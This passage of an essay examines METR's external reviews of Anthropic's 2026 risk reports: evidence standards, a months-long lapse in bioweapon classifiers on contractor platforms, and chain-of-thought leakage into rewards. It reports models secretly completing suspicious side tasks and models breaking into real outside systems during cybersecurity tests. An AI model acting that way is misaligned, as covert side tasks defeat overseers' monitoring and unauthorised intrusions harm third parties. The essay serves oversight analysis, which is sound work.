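- Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. METR first rated the lack of information about this as a significant issue, then downgraded it to minor when Anthropic supplied the results. It also learned that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the training environments, and that people had done a basic check of those.
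- Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. METR wanted to know why, and dropped the objection once Anthropic told it something about the cause.
- Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks. It told METR privately that the experiments had problems and that the real score was probably lower. METR worried slightly less about this result, and slightly more about undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

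Some of this information never reached the risk report, so a member of the public can see that METR withdrew an objection but can't always judge whether it was right to. Most of the private answers made METR less worried. That may be because its objections were mistaken, or because a company has more reason to search for reassuring facts than for alarming ones. But the corrected answer about chain-of-thought training shows that questions can also reveal bad news.

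Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, but it didn't. METR rephrased only one minor issue, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block publication.

### Can a reviewer reject an argument and accept its conclusion?

METR did this in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, apparently the one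 METR had criticized in March.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and its wording may have influenced respondents. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work. It had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

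The miscount probably made little difference. If more than 17 per cent of all employees disagreed, the chance of 16 randomly chosen employees all saying no would be less than 5 per cent. With 15 employees, that threshold is 18 per cent. In the Model M survey, by contrast, one wrong entry reversed the majority. A reviewer who finds a clerical error should therefore work out how much it changes the result before deciding how serious it is.

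Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. But METR had since tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research.

With a single rating, METR would have had to approve a bad argument or reject a conclusion it believed. By rating the argument and the conclusion separately, it could accept the conclusion and still tell Anthropic that the evidence needed work. This matters because Anthropic may use the same kind of argument about its next model, when the conclusion may be false. Separate ratings might also reduce belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true, though apparently nobody has tested this.

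METR's scale doesn't fully separate judgments about an argument from judgments about its conclusion. An issue is "critical" only if it is severe enough to affect the main conclusion. Reviewers who already believe the conclusion for other reasons may therefore grade even a fatal flaw in the argument as only "significant". It would be cleaner to ask whether the argument, given the flaw, would still support its conclusion if the reviewer had no other evidence.

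In March, METR said it would be less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This outside evidence is reasonable for a model already on sale, but a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't have it yet, so the argument has to be good enough without it.

METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and recommended that people read the original. Publishing both is useful because if a company corrects its report and the reviewer publishes only the final verdict, outsiders can't see what was wrong the first time.

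### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic published its next risk report, *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August 2026. The part about misalignment is closer to a structured safety argument than the earlier reports were. It defines its terms, sets out eight main claims with numbered subclaims, and has a section on its limitations. But the most serious disclosure is in the section on chemical and biological weapons.

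Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with making biological weapons. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the same figures from Anthropic's report.

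The cause was a flag meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. An inspector checking the classifiers' records would therefore have found no trace of the unprotected conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written during those months. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

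Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The search is decent evidence for this, but reading flagged transcripts can't show how many dangerous ones the model failed to flag. More broadly, Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Could a reviewer have known?

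Anthropic published its February risk report while the gap was still open. It now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its assessment of what the risk was in February from very low to low.

The February report includes a section on universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. But contractors didn't need a jailbreak, because the classifiers weren't running for them. Evidence that the classifiers are hard to defeat therefore doesn't show that the risk from contractors is low.

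None of METR's three reviews covered this part of Anthropic's case. Two were about sabotage by the model itself, and the third was about automated research. The report on Opus 4 explicitly left out the danger of helping novices make biological weapons. So the gap was outside what METR had agreed to check.

A reviewer who read the biological section would hardly have done better, since its writers apparently didn't know about the gap either. A diagram would not have revealed the gap.

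A format could have helped if it had required Anthropic to state that the classifiers ran on all traffic from people outside the company. Somebody would then have needed evidence, which an engineer could have gathered by listing every route to the models and sending a message that the classifiers ought to block along each one. This would probably have exposed the problem if the list included the feedback platforms. METR does ask about coverage when it can. Its March review, for example, recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its staff's use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, instead of about 10 per cent.

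The chain of thought is a more awkward example because METR had asked about it directly. Questions can correct a careless answer, but they can't make a company disclose a problem it hasn't found. By August, thezvi reports, Anthropic had found that its models' reasoning had leaked into the calculation of rewards in several training runs. The leak affected an estimated 0.2 per cent of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1 per cent for a later model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic admitted that it had discovered more of these leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

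### Who reviewed the August report?

When Anthropic published the August report, no outside organization had reviewed it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that version 3.0 of the company's safety policy requires outside review only when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted its report. In April 2026, Anthropic also began allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request a review, but the trust had not requested one.

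Readers could still criticize the reasoning, and the numbered claims seem to have made this easier. Working through them one at a time, thezvi noticed an inconsistency. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported rating the risk from misalignment "very low", although it had chosen "low" to be cautious. But in its eighth claim, it rated one part of that risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as low, and the total can't be lower than one of its parts. In addition, thezvi pointed out that several steps in the argument, such as dividing misalignment into known and unknown kinds, were true by definition and so added no evidence.

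Anthropic also asked an instance of its model Mythos 5 whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew, and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 called the draft candid and largely faithful, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report.

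A Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models has a conflict of interest, as acknowledged in the review. But the model could compare the text with the company's records, which a reader with only the text cannot do.

METR later reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could again have vetoed publication.

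For the second review, in November, METR had much more access, including to extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, the point at which automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. As in the first review, METR accepted the conclusion about catastrophe but doubted a claim supporting it. Neither review covers the section on biological weapons.

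In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. Closing that gap would not have been enough for the classifiers, because Anthropic didn't understand its own system. METR's team would have had to test something that everyone at Anthropic assumed was working.

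Preparing for an outside review can also lead a company to find problems it missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its partner had set up the tests wrongly, so models that were supposed to be working in a simulation were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, which the company found in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others, which staff found while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

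In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system during testing. Because this didn't happen in public use, METR's remark in March about weeks of use without major incidents was still correct. But neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the break-in when METR was deciding how far to trust the model.
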